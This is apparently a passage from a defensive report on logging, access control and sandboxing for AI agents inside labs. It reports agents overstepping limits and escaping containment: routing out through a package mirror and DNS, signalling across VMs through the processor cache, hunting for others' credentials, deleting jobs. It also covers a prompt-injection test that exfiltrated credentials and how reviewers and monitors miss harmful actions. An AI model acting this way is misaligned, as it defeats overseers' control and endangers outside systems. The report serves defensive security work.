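Schneier and Kelsey note that if the connection is fast and reliable, the machine can simply send each entry to the trusted machine as it is written. Most lab clusters have such a connection, so changing the keys matters mainly for entries that wait on a local disk during an outage. The design also encrypts each entry with a key that depends on the entry's type, which may be more useful to labs because they could let an auditor read network records without revealing prompts.

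### Merkle trees and outside checkpoints

Hash chains are slow to check. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the operator has to supply every link between that entry and a fingerprint the auditor already trusts. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that this could take 800 MB for a log of 80 million events, while their own design needed about 3 KB.

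A Merkle tree lets an auditor check that an entry is in the log without rehashing the whole log. The log hashes each entry, then repeatedly combines and hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, covers every entry. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) gives an example with seven entries. An auditor who has the fourth entry and the root needs only three more hashes: one for the third entry, one for the first two entries combined, and one for entries five to seven combined. If hashing the fourth entry and combining the result with these hashes in order reproduces the root, the entry is in the log. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof.

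A tree can also show that a log has only grown. Suppose the auditor kept the root from when the log had four entries, and the log now has seven. Combining the old root with the hash for entries five to seven should give the new root, but it won't if someone has changed any of the first four entries.

Crosby and Wallach also built searches whose results an auditor can verify. A lab could flag every action that touches model weights, and each branch of the tree would carry a flag if anything beneath it had one. The hashes include the flags, so the log's operator can hand over all the flagged actions and prove that none is missing. The same method lets a lab delete old, unimportant entries and prove that it deleted nothing else.

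These protections don't work without auditing. If the log's operator knows that nobody will check a particular root, the operator can rewrite the entries beneath it. Crosby and Wallach show that random checks are enough to make repeated tampering very hard to hide.

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that verify websites' identities, uses almost the same tree. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest operator can still show different versions of the log to different people. The usual remedy is outside witnesses. As Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains, a witness receives each checkpoint, a short statement of the log's current root, and signs it only if it is consistent with the checkpoints that witness signed before. One witness can confirm that a log only grows, but detecting different versions takes several witnesses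 who can compare what they received.

An AI company can't publish its agents' prompts, but it doesn't need to. Mih (2026), in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, proposes keeping the log private and sending out only checkpoints, which reveal how many entries the log has and how often the company issues them. The proposal is an individual draft, not an agreed standard, but several of its rules suit a lab:

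- The company declares a maximum interval between checkpoints, so that a missing one is noticeable.
- A witness run by the company itself counts only as a backup copy.
- The company can't claim outside protection for entries made since the last witnessed checkpoint.

Labs would not have to build all of this from scratch. Filippo Valsorda, who has written about adding such a log to an existing service, describes a range of compatible tools and public infrastructure.

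### What cryptography cannot do

Hashes protect only recorded entries. If an agent acts through a channel that nobody records, the log will still pass every hash check. Finding such gaps requires separate tests of whether the log is complete.

Cryptography also can't correct an entry that was false when the system wrote it. If an agent uses a forged administrator credential, the log may preserve the wrong name. Schneier and Kelsey write that an intruder who takes over a logging machine can make it record whatever they want. Witnesses can't detect false entries because they never receive the entries. Mih adds that witnessing a log doesn't prove it is the company's only log.

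The best defence against false entries is to collect records from independent systems. To avoid detection, an agent that falsified its own transcript would also have to falsify the network log for the same period.

### How much data a lab would have to store and read

A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. It uses round numbers chosen for illustration:

- 30,000 agents run around the clock.
- Each agent takes one action every ten seconds.
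- Each action produces 5 KB of log data, including its result.

Together the agents take 3,000 actions a second, or about 259 million a day. Logging 5 KB per action produces about 1.3 TB a day, or 473 TB a year. Twenty-four 20 TB hard drives would hold one copy of a year's log.

The total depends heavily on entry size. Agents often resend their whole working history to the model at each step, and logging 200 KB of history every time would take about 52 TB a day. The lab should therefore record only what is new at each step.

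Hashing the entries is also manageable. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core in 2009, and 10,500 when other hardware did the signing. Their events were far smaller than 5 KB, but a modern processor can easily hash 15 MB a second.

Reading the log is much harder. If a person spent five seconds on each action, one day's log would take 360,000 hours to read. That is a full day's work for 45,000 people, more than the number of agents. Anthropic's wider search of its transcripts relied on an automated first pass for the same reason. An AI monitor would have to read more than 300 billion tokens a day. Tokens are the units of text that language models process, and this estimate assumes roughly four characters per token.

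### The case for logging all internal use

*AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, an essay based on public materials, argues that companies should at least log all internal use of their frontier models, analyse the logs and follow up on anything concerning. Its main reason is that companies use unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyse the results of safety tests, and a model doing this work could weaken the safeguards meant to contain it. One reader pointed out that this could also happen by accident, since AI models have already removed essential features from code while trying to improve it.

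The essay warns that most internal use is probably unmonitored. That no longer fairly describes OpenAI, which monitors its internal coding agents. But OpenAI says its earlier efforts focused more on coding than on research workloads, where the Hugging Face incident began. It now aims to monitor every workload in which a model has tools.

Logging all work takes more effort than logging only high-risk work, but a lab can't reliably tell in advance which work is high-risk. OpenAI's trouble started in ordinary training tasks. When a lab learns of a new kind of misbehaviour, it can also search complete logs for earlier cases. Logging doesn't restrict agents or researchers, so it should meet less resistance than most other controls.

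A complete log also creates risks. Tool results can contain passwords and unreleased research, which would make the log a valuable target, and staff may object to having their conversations with a model recorded. The lab can strip known credentials before storage and encrypt the rest by type. It can also store the content separately from the hashes, as Mih suggests, so that it can later erase the content without breaking the hash chain.

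Deciding how long to keep the content is harder. Anthropic found its January incident in August, which it could not have done if it had deleted the transcripts after 90 days.

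## How is an agent limited to the access it needs?

A permission system sets what an agent can do before it acts, while a log helps investigators afterward. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, separates what the agent can technically do from when it has to ask for approval. Credentials and sandboxes set the technical limits, and approval rules cover actions that are possible but risky.

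### Own authority and borrowed authority

The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it run with the permissions of the employee who launched it. The agent can then reach everything that employee can, most of which is unrelated to the task.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a prompt that looked routine but included an instruction to send out the employee's cloud credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repeats. Checking the agent's actions against the user's wishes did not help, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have worked, such as keeping the credentials where the agent could not access them.

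The alternative is to give each run its own identity and rights. But if the agent has wider rights than the person who launches it, a junior employee could use it to read data that the company had refused them. A sensible rule is that an agent working for someone gets only the rights they both have. If research agents may read datasets A and B, and the researcher may read B and C, the run can read only B.

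Anthropic has not settled on one approach for all its products, but it expects to combine rights granted to the agent itself with rights inherited from the user. In Claude Cowork, its desktop agent, the user's credentials stay in the computer's key store. Each session gets a token with narrower rights, which the company can revoke without locking the user out.

Agents that launch helper agents need a similar rule, under which a helper never gets more rights than its parent. The system has to enforce this rule because an agent's instructions can be out of date. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to launch helpers with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the helper meant to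 delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the launch.

### Short-lived credentials and the broker

Least privilege limits how long a credential lasts as well as what it can access. A stolen key that expires after an hour gives a thief far less time than one that lasts 90 days, but an agent taking one action every ten seconds could still take 360 actions in that hour. Short-lived keys therefore still need narrow permissions and must be quick to revoke.

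According to ai.rud.is, contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in April 2026 to get a key to Anthropic's models, and could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. A key that expired after an hour would not have fixed the flaw, but the contractors would have had to exploit it again every hour, giving Anthropic more chances to notice.

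In its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it makes privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour. It also rejects operations on sensitive resources that come from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid. The location check makes a stolen key much less useful to an outside attacker, but it does little against an agent that already works inside an approved location, so a lab should tie each agent's credential to one sandbox.

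Agents can do most of their work without holding valuable keys at all. A broker is a service that keeps the keys outside the agent's environment and uses them on the agent's behalf. A typical design works like this:

1. The system that starts the run gives the sandbox proof of its identity, which works only from that sandbox.
2. The agent sends the broker a request that contains no key.
3. The broker checks the identity and looks up what the run may do.
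4. If the rules allow the request, the broker adds the key and passes the request on, or issues a token for that one operation.
5. The broker logs its decision and returns the result without the key.

After its July incidents, Anthropic asked outside evaluators to keep the keys for its models outside the test environment. The change also leaves fewer keys for agents to find there, since agents that hit an obstacle sometimes look for other people's keys. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's incident log in which an agent failed to log in to a service and began searching configuration files for other credentials.

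A broker can also check which credentials a request carries, as well as where it is going. Instructions hidden in a file once led Claude Cowork to upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network rules allowed traffic to Anthropic, which the product needs, but did not check whose account received the files. Anthropic added a proxy that passes only requests carrying the session's own token. It now assumes that an agent allowed to contact a service can use every function the service offers.

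A broker creates a risk by gathering keys in one place, as OpenAI's cloud store did in July. A lab can reduce this risk by running separate brokers for research tools, model weights and monitoring, with different administrators. Anthropic requires its internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate, which should make it harder for an agent to pose as a trusted service.

### Standing access and two-person approval

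Standing access is access that an account keeps even when no one is using it. Each account with standing access is another one that an agent could borrow, misuse or steal. In April, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort that reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing model weights or customer data. Employees can instead request access when they need it, for a stated purpose and a limited time.

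Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to model weights. The same rule suits changes to monitoring, the permission system, and who has access to what. Both approvers need to be people, since two copies of one model may make the same mistake. If an agent prepared the change, the employee who launched the agent should count as the first person, and the second should come from another team. Both should read the change itself, because the agent's summary may be wrong. They should also approve it with something the agent can't operate, such as a physical security key. Otherwise an agent running as an employee could give that employee's approval.

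Anthropic acknowledges that its protection of model weights does not cover sophisticated insiders, which it defines as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. If agents count as insiders, the protection would not cover any agent with that kind of access.

### A permission table for one research agent

The agent from the earlier example, which tests a learning-rate schedule on a small language model, may edit research code and start small experiments. It may not read the weights of the company's other models, change monitoring settings or grant access. The limits in the table below are invented for illustration, and anything not listed is denied.

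| Resource | Allowed | Escalated | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Read research code and edit a separate copy | Merge edits into the shared code (human reviewer) | Edit the code of monitors or the permission system |
| Data | Read the assigned dataset | Read another research dataset (its owner) | Read customer data |
| Chips | 8 chips for 6 hours per run, and 200 chip-hours in total | Anything larger (the researcher) | Stop or change other people's jobs |
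| Weights | Read and write the small model in training | Nothing | Read any other model's weights |
| Monitoring | Send log entries | Nothing | Read or change the settings |
| Access | Request access for itself | Nothing | Create credentials or grant rights |

Over the course of a day, the agent might make these requests:

- **Edit the training script.** The system allows this immediately, since the agent is editing a separate copy and anyone can undo the change.
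- **Start a run on 8 chips for 4 hours.** The broker subtracts 32 chip-hours from the total of 200 and issues a credential that expires with the job. Without the total, the agent could start 100 runs of the maximum size and use 4,800 chip-hours, although each run was small.
- **Start a run on 64 chips.** The system holds the request and shows the researcher the exact command and its cost. The researcher approves one run of three hours, after which the limit goes back to 8 chips.
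- **Read the flagship model's weights, to compare results.** The system refuses, and the researcher can't override it. The refusal points the agent to a service where it can send the flagship model questions and get answers without touching the weights.
- **Raise a monitor's alert threshold, because the larger run keeps setting it off.** The system refuses and forwards the request to the monitoring team. The threshold may really be wrong, in which case two people on that team can approve a change.
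- **Launch a helper and give it a second dataset.** The system creates the helper with some of the parent's rights but refuses to add the dataset. The parent can still ask the dataset's owner for access.
- **Merge the new schedule into the shared code.** A human reviews the edit. When the task ends, the broker revokes any credentials that remain.

The refusals hardly hinder this agent, because each time it has another way to continue its task, unlike the agents that OpenAI gave impossible tasks.

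### How well people review requests

In the example, people handle every escalated request. That works for a few requests a day, but people stop paying attention when there are more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see.

For the same article, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught six that the reviewer missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so engineers at a lab would probably do better. Anthropic also published these figures to support a change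 to its own product.

Frequent prompts take time, and people who tire of them write rules that approve whole classes of command in advance. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had told Codex to allow every command that starts with "python". Python is a general programming language, so the rule allows almost anything.

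### Automated approval by a second model

OpenAI's auto-review replaces most of these prompts with a decision by another model. Codex works freely inside its sandbox. Before it acts outside the sandbox, a separate agent receives the planned action and recent context, and approves or refuses based on the user's intent, the security policy and the likely damage. A refusal includes a reason so that Codex can try something safer, and repeated refusals end the session. The reviewer is separate because an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat an approval rule as one more obstacle.

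In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone.

On invented test cases, auto-review refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent went further than the user wanted. For actions prompted by hostile text, it refused 99.3% in three categories of attack and 90.2% across all categories, though most of the extra misses were minor. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the system offers no guarantee and does not defend against a scheming model. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where auto-review does not check actions.

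OpenAI's account of how it runs Codex internally, published on 8 May, places auto-review among several fixed controls (OpenAI, 2026). Rules allow common harmless commands, such as viewing proposed code changes, and can block dangerous ones or send them for approval. Codex needs approval to contact unfamiliar websites. Its login credentials stay in the operating system's key store. Administrators set requirements that users cannot override, including one that keeps Codex in a sandbox. Users can challenge a refusal by auto-review, but the reviewer can refuse again if company policy forbids the action, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation.

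Anthropic's equivalent, auto mode, is the default for Claude Code inside the company. It allows reading, searching and edits within the project folder without review, and sends most other actions to a classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision, or tool results, which might contain hostile instructions. It checks again when an agent passes work to a helper, since the helper would otherwise treat the agent's instructions as the user's. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

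In tests on 10,000 real commands from Anthropic staff, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified it as approved by the user. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an 81% miss rate on 128 deliberately ambiguous infrastructure tasks.

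Even a low miss rate adds up if the agent can keep trying. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of dangerous actions and each attempt is independent. An agent that makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. If the system stops it after three attempts, the chance falls to 27%. This is why both companies limit the number of refusals an agent can receive.

### OpenAI's test on the incident's recorded runs

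After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran auto-review on recordings of some of the agents' runs. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI was testing its own product on its own incident, and it gives no figures for the number of runs or the share of actions flagged.

A recording also can't show what the agents would have done after auto-review refused an action. They might have given up, or tried something that auto-review would have missed. Because they shared what they found, one missed action could have helped many of them. Still, the test suggests that auto-review was a useful control that OpenAI already had but didn't use in the evaluations where the incident happened.

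### Review of infrastructure changes

Approving individual commands isn't enough when agents also write the code that runs the lab, because a bad change can remain in place for months. Anthropic has a Claude model review code changes before they take effect. The model looks for common errors, obvious security flaws and differences between what a change is supposed to do and what it does. Humans also review code before it enters the company's shared codebases. These checks cover most of the important infrastructure code but only some of the research code, which staff merge into the main codebase less often.

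According to the April report, Anthropic had not tested its sandboxes and auto mode against the kinds of sabotage and escape that the report considers, and thought Mythos Preview could probably bypass at least one of them. It still expected the controls to reduce the risk slightly and make misbehaviour easier to detect.

### Why least privilege is hard in research

In open-ended research, each finding changes what the agent needs to look at next, so nobody can list in advance the access it will need. If the lab grants too little, the agent has to stop and wait for approvals, but granting everything it might need gives it far more access than it will use.

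Labs can use the records of similar tasks, grant an agent the access those tasks used, and escalate requests for anything more. They then need to prune these permissions regularly, because each approved exception tends to become part of the next agent's starting permissions.

Agents can't be relied on to judge what access they need. An Anthropic employee asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. Auto mode detected the mismatch and blocked the action, according to Anthropic. Requests can also be unclear about whose property is involved. When another user asked an agent to cancel "my job", it picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to someone else.

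Individually harmless permissions can also be harmful together. The research agent in the table may edit code and start experiments. If experiments ran under a cluster account that could read every model's weights, the agent's own code could read them too, even if the table didn't allow it. Running each experiment with the agent's rights instead of the cluster's prevents this. OpenAI's message board also came from two ordinary permissions, to write files and to read them. OpenAI warns that agents can combine permissions and flaws into routes that nobody notices when assessing each permission or flaw separately.

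Reviewing every combination of permissions by hand is impractical, since forty permissions make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. A lab can treat each permission as a step from one system to another, and have a program search for any series of steps that leads from a research agent to the weights, the monitors or the power to grant access. Anthropic already runs automatic tests of this general kind on new infrastructure code, for example to confirm that two machines meant to be isolated from each other still are. Running the search before each change to permissions would catch a dangerous combination before any agent could use it.

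## What does a sandbox have to withstand?

Permissions limit an agent only if it can't bypass them, and a sandbox is meant to stop it from doing so. In July, OpenAI's agents exploited flaws that neither the company nor its supplier knew about. Engineers building a sandbox for models that capable have to assume it contains an undiscovered flaw, but they can limit how much any one flaw exposes.

### Levels of isolation

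On 1 July, ten days before agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj compared sandboxes for agents in a public talk, which the trade publication The Stack covered.

The simplest option is to run an agent's command as a process, an ordinary running program, on the host machine. This is fast, but the process interacts directly with the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices for the whole machine.

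A container limits what the program can see and do on the machine. Linux can hide other programs, files and networks from it, cap its memory and processor time, and block some of its requests to the kernel. But all containers on a machine share the host's kernel. gVisor, an open-source tool from Google, intercepts many of the program's requests before they reach that kernel, so an attacker may need one flaw in gVisor and another in the host.

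A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own kernel, which the processor's hardware helps separate from the host. An agent that takes complete control of that kernel is still inside the sandbox. To get out, it needs a flaw in the virtualisation software, such as in the parts that imitate disks and network cards. Bhardwaj argued for microVMs for this reason, though he said they make escape much harder, not impossible.

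A lab can also run high-risk work on a separate cluster with its own machines, network, credentials and administrators. Physical separation, or air-gapping, goes further and leaves no network link to the outside.

| Isolation | Where the flaw is | What the agent could then reach |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Host's kernel | The whole machine and every job on it |
| Container | Host's kernel | The whole machine, including all its other containers |
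| MicroVM | The microVM's own kernel | Nothing beyond its own sandbox |
| MicroVM | Virtualisation software | The host and the other microVMs on it |
| Separate cluster | The cluster's management system | Every machine in the cluster, and any system the cluster can contact |
| Physical separation | Any software inside | Everything inside, but outside systems only through people or equipment that cross the gap |

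Moving from containers to microVMs is worthwhile because kernel flaws turn up regularly, and a single kernel separates an agent in a container from all the other workloads on the host. But microVMs alone would not have stopped the agent that took over the virtual machine around its sandbox on 9 July. It left through the package mirror, and stronger isolation between the agent and the host would not have closed that route.

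A separate cluster helps only if it is isolated from other clusters. A single break-in may compromise two clusters that share a login system, a storage service or a private network link. OpenAI now designs its research environment assuming that agents may take over a machine or even an entire cluster, and wants them to have few or no paths out if they do.

Few people propose air-gapping for everyday research. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that it would require research teams at data centres around the world, and he doubted that the extra security would justify the cost, according to Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* (2026). A cheaper option is a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction. A diode pointing inwards could deliver packages and datasets and let nothing out. However, a lab also needs to get results, logs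 and trained weights out, so it has to open an outward channel, and some of the data it carries is text that an agent wrote.

Text and files from an agent can be dangerous. A malicious file could attack a grading program that opens it outside the sandbox. During its investigation, OpenAI found that models had tried to inject code into an automated grader's environment. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation both for the code that models write and for software that a model's output could compromise.

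Virtual machines on one computer also share its processor. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that, in later tests, OpenAI's agents passed messages between isolated machines through the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. This kind of flaw lets agents communicate but gives them no control over the host. OpenAI added monitoring checks for such collaboration. Using different computers for workloads that must stay apart would remove this channel, but would leave some capacity idle.

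### Outbound traffic and indirect routes

A sandbox usually needs some network access, because the agent inside it needs packages, data and a connection to the model that drives it. The safest starting point is to block all outbound traffic and then allow named destinations one at a time. Allowing everything except known bad destinations fails as soon as an agent finds a bad destination that nobody listed.

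Even a short list of allowed destinations can include a route to the internet. For example, a sandbox may be allowed to contact a package mirror inside the company, and the mirror has to contact the internet to fetch new packages. If an agent can make the mirror send requests on its behalf, the agent has internet access in practice, while traffic through the firewall between the sandbox and the mirror looks like ordinary internal traffic. OpenAI calls such routes transitive and warns that cloud infrastructure and private network links can create them too. When engineers allow a service, they should therefore assume that the agent may gain every connection the service has.

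OpenAI's research environment had another service of this kind, a web cache that supplied some workloads with internet content under central rules. On 26 May, agents used it to write to Hugging Face as well as to read from the web. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this episode to the July breach. The rules for a service meant for reading should block write requests.

Almost every network also has a DNS server, which turns names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses. On 20 September, after OpenAI had removed live internet access from frontier training, a model got out through a DNS misconfiguration. In a sealed environment, the DNS server should answer only for internal names and forward no queries to outside servers.

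Removing a shared service is often better than guarding it. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that OpenAI's agents didn't need a live package proxy. He would have had them ask people or agents outside the sandbox to put packages in a read-only location. A read-only folder can't send requests to the internet, and agents can't leave notes for each other in it. Agents have to wait when a package is missing, but the lab could reduce the waiting by stocking the folder with packages that similar tasks have used before.

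A sandbox's firewall should run outside it, on a gateway that the agent's traffic has to cross. If the firewall runs inside the sandbox, an agent that gains administrator rights there can switch it off. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked a direct connection from an agent that already controlled its virtual machine.

In a cloud service, an agent may not need to touch the firewall. Engineers create network routes there by sending commands to a management system, so anyone with the right credential can open a new route. OpenAI's agents created load balancers in the company's cloud on 19 July. OpenAI has since been adding controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries or creating new outbound paths. No credential that can change the network should be within reach of the sandbox or any service the sandbox can contact.

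### What the labs rebuilt after the summer

OpenAI removed the package mirror, cut off the research environment's network access and required microVMs for every workload there. It then went through its paused workloads one by one, moving safety and alignment work first. By 19 August, some training and evaluation of Astra, its next model, met the new standard, but a significant number of workloads still needed an upgraded environment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

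OpenAI's new design has two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure. If a mistake opens the sandbox's layer, the cluster's layer should still block the traffic. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can contact. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), compromising a single workload or service should no longer automatically give an attacker wider network access.

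OpenAI's August plan still allowed some lower-risk research workloads to fetch live web pages, case by case. *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) describes the company's stricter setup for frontier training, an "offline world" where agents can browse, search and use applications in a stored copy of part of the web without contacting a real site. Agents may communicate only with other agents that have authorisation. OpenAI says it will keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that it hasn't said what those safeguards would be.

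"Offline" describes what the agents can reach, not whether OpenAI's data centres are air-gapped. The company considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026). A configuration mistake in any of those connections could give the agents a route out.

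Anthropic had less to rebuild in its own clusters because its security work in the spring had already blocked all outbound traffic by default and retired some shared internal services. Anthropic overlooked cyber evaluations in that work, and now wants them to run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, unless the test requires the internet. In that case, Anthropic and the evaluator must first decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

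Before every evaluation, someone also has to verify that the sandbox is sealed. In one simple check, a program inside the sandbox tries to reach an outside address, and the evaluation starts only if the attempt fails.

Anthropic also changed the wording of its prompts. It now asks evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" where they might earlier have written that the model had no access. If the sandbox fails and the model can reach the internet, the old wording becomes false and may lead the model to treat real systems as part of a simulation. The new instruction still applies in that case, although a model can disobey it.

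Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations and found no model that had broken out of the company's sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside systems. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, but none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Anthropic has moved its high-risk cyber tests to stronger isolation.

The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, to match the tools a real attacker would have. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber tests after its own incident. Before resuming them, it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations in real time, and reconsidered the design of the tests and their environments. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cybersecurity authority,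 supported the work. By 1 October the institute could resume most of its evaluations, though it described this as the end of a first phase. Tighter internet controls may make the tests less realistic, so the institute has to weigh how accurately it can measure a model's abilities against the risk that the model attacks a real target.

The Australian government published more general advice on 12 November, in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026). It tells organisations to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, to issue short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns them against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The advice is mainly for senior leaders who authorise cyber testing, and it doesn't cover production environments. A lab would have to extend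 it to the coding agents that work on its live systems every day.

### Testing a sandbox with the lab's own models

A secure sandbox may become insecure within weeks, because staff make mistakes and several harmless-looking changes can combine into a gap. OpenAI concludes that companies need to test their most important security rules continuously, with AI agents that try to break them.

Such a test begins with a rule that a program can check, such as "nothing in this sandbox can contact the internet". Engineers then ask a model to find a way to break it. Anthropic advises its partners to have the model study the sandbox's configuration before trying to escape. The model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the test environment has no internet access, and ideally the whole sandbox sits inside a second one that still contains the model if it escapes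 the first. Engineers repair any flaw the model finds and run the test again.

OpenAI ran this kind of test during its September pause, and TechCentral.ie reports that its agents used hundreds of billions of tokens. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of virtual machines, and hardware channels between sandboxes that should have been isolated. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it could and contributed fixes to the Linux kernel, gVisor and other open-source projects. It has since reserved computing power for continuous testing and includes the results in its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. It bases decisions to continue frontier training on these safety cases.

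These results support testing sandboxes, but they don't justify trusting any single boundary. OpenAI had spent two months hardening its environment, and its agents still found ways out of the virtual machines.

A test that finds nothing is harder to interpret. If agents make 3,000 separate attempts to escape and all fail, the lab can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a million similar attempts would produce about 1,000 escapes. Ordinary agents try to escape far less often than agents told to, but a large training run gives them many more opportunities, and the next model may find flaws that the current one can't. If the lab uses its own models for these tests, a model that was hiding its intentions could also leave the best escape route out of its report.

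### Is sandboxing enough?

Some critics think OpenAI's failure was mostly in execution. Keirstead argued that the company should have isolated the environment so fully that outbound traffic was impossible, and said that high-security tests normally run behind a hardware data diode. It also appeared to him that OpenAI had done no monitoring beyond recording the model's output.

His criticism of the package proxy holds up well, since OpenAI later removed the mirror, but his criticism of the monitoring went too far. He spoke soon after OpenAI's first disclosure, before the company's technical report described the alerts of June and July. The Stack also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned, after models escaped their environments in earlier tests, that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident.

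In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Matthew Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, assesses other people's arguments in the dispute. He sharply criticizes OpenAI for ignoring the early signs of the message board and for rebuilding the mirror in early July without fixing a flaw in its Linux kernel that had been public for weeks. This part of his account supports the view that competent, ordinary security work would have prevented much of the damage.

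But Green also points out that agents kept getting out. When he wrote, at the end of September, OpenAI had put far more effort into containment than most companies ever will, yet a model had just found a new route through DNS, and outside researchers were still discovering traces of agent activity on public websites. Lowyat.NET reports that an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, replying on X to people who asked why the company didn't simply disconnect its models, called sandboxing harder than it sounds but tractable. Those descriptions can both be true, because engineers can close each route they discover without being able to show that no others remain.

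Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that labs moved quickly to lock their systems down after the summer, but their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with the models. Her essay, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, argues that nobody can contain or control what they can't see. Anthropic's incidents fit this argument closely, since the company took months to learn that its environments were open. OpenAI's delays in May and June suggest that detection also has to lead to a decision.

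The labs now largely agree that a sandbox is not enough by itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) draws that lesson from the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI layers its safeguards so that if one fails, others prevent harm, limit it or raise an alarm. It relies most on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it knows least about a model's behaviour. As a model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding software.

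### When layers multiply protection

Layers make escape less likely because an escape attempt has to get past all of them. If an attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the sandbox's network rules and a 1% chance of getting past the cluster's, and the two failures are independent, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past both.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that breaks both layers at once, such as a stolen administrator credential. That cause alone lets through 1 attempt in 1,000, ten times as many as before. A third layer with the same weakness barely helps, because the shared cause still lets through about 1 attempt in 1,000. Three independent layers would let through only 1 in a million.

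OpenAI's July incident had shared causes of this sort. The sandbox's rules and those of the network outside it both made an exception for the package mirror, so an agent that could exploit the mirror did not have to defeat either set of rules. The cloud store with keys to both the mirror and the monitoring tool was another shared cause. Two firewalls can also fail together if they run the same flawed software, or if one engineer copies a mistaken setting into both.

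The multiplication also assumes that an agent has to beat every layer in a single attempt. If it can save its progress, it can work on one layer at a time. In the example, an agent that has to beat two independent layers in the same attempt needs 10,000 attempts on average. An agent that keeps its foothold after beating the first layer needs about 100 attempts for each, or 200 in total. OpenAI's agents kept their progress by creating a lasting account on the mirror and by posting credentials and techniques for others to use. Layers therefore depend partly on rebuilding every sandbox from a clean copy after each run, revoking its credentials and blocking unauthorised communication between agents.

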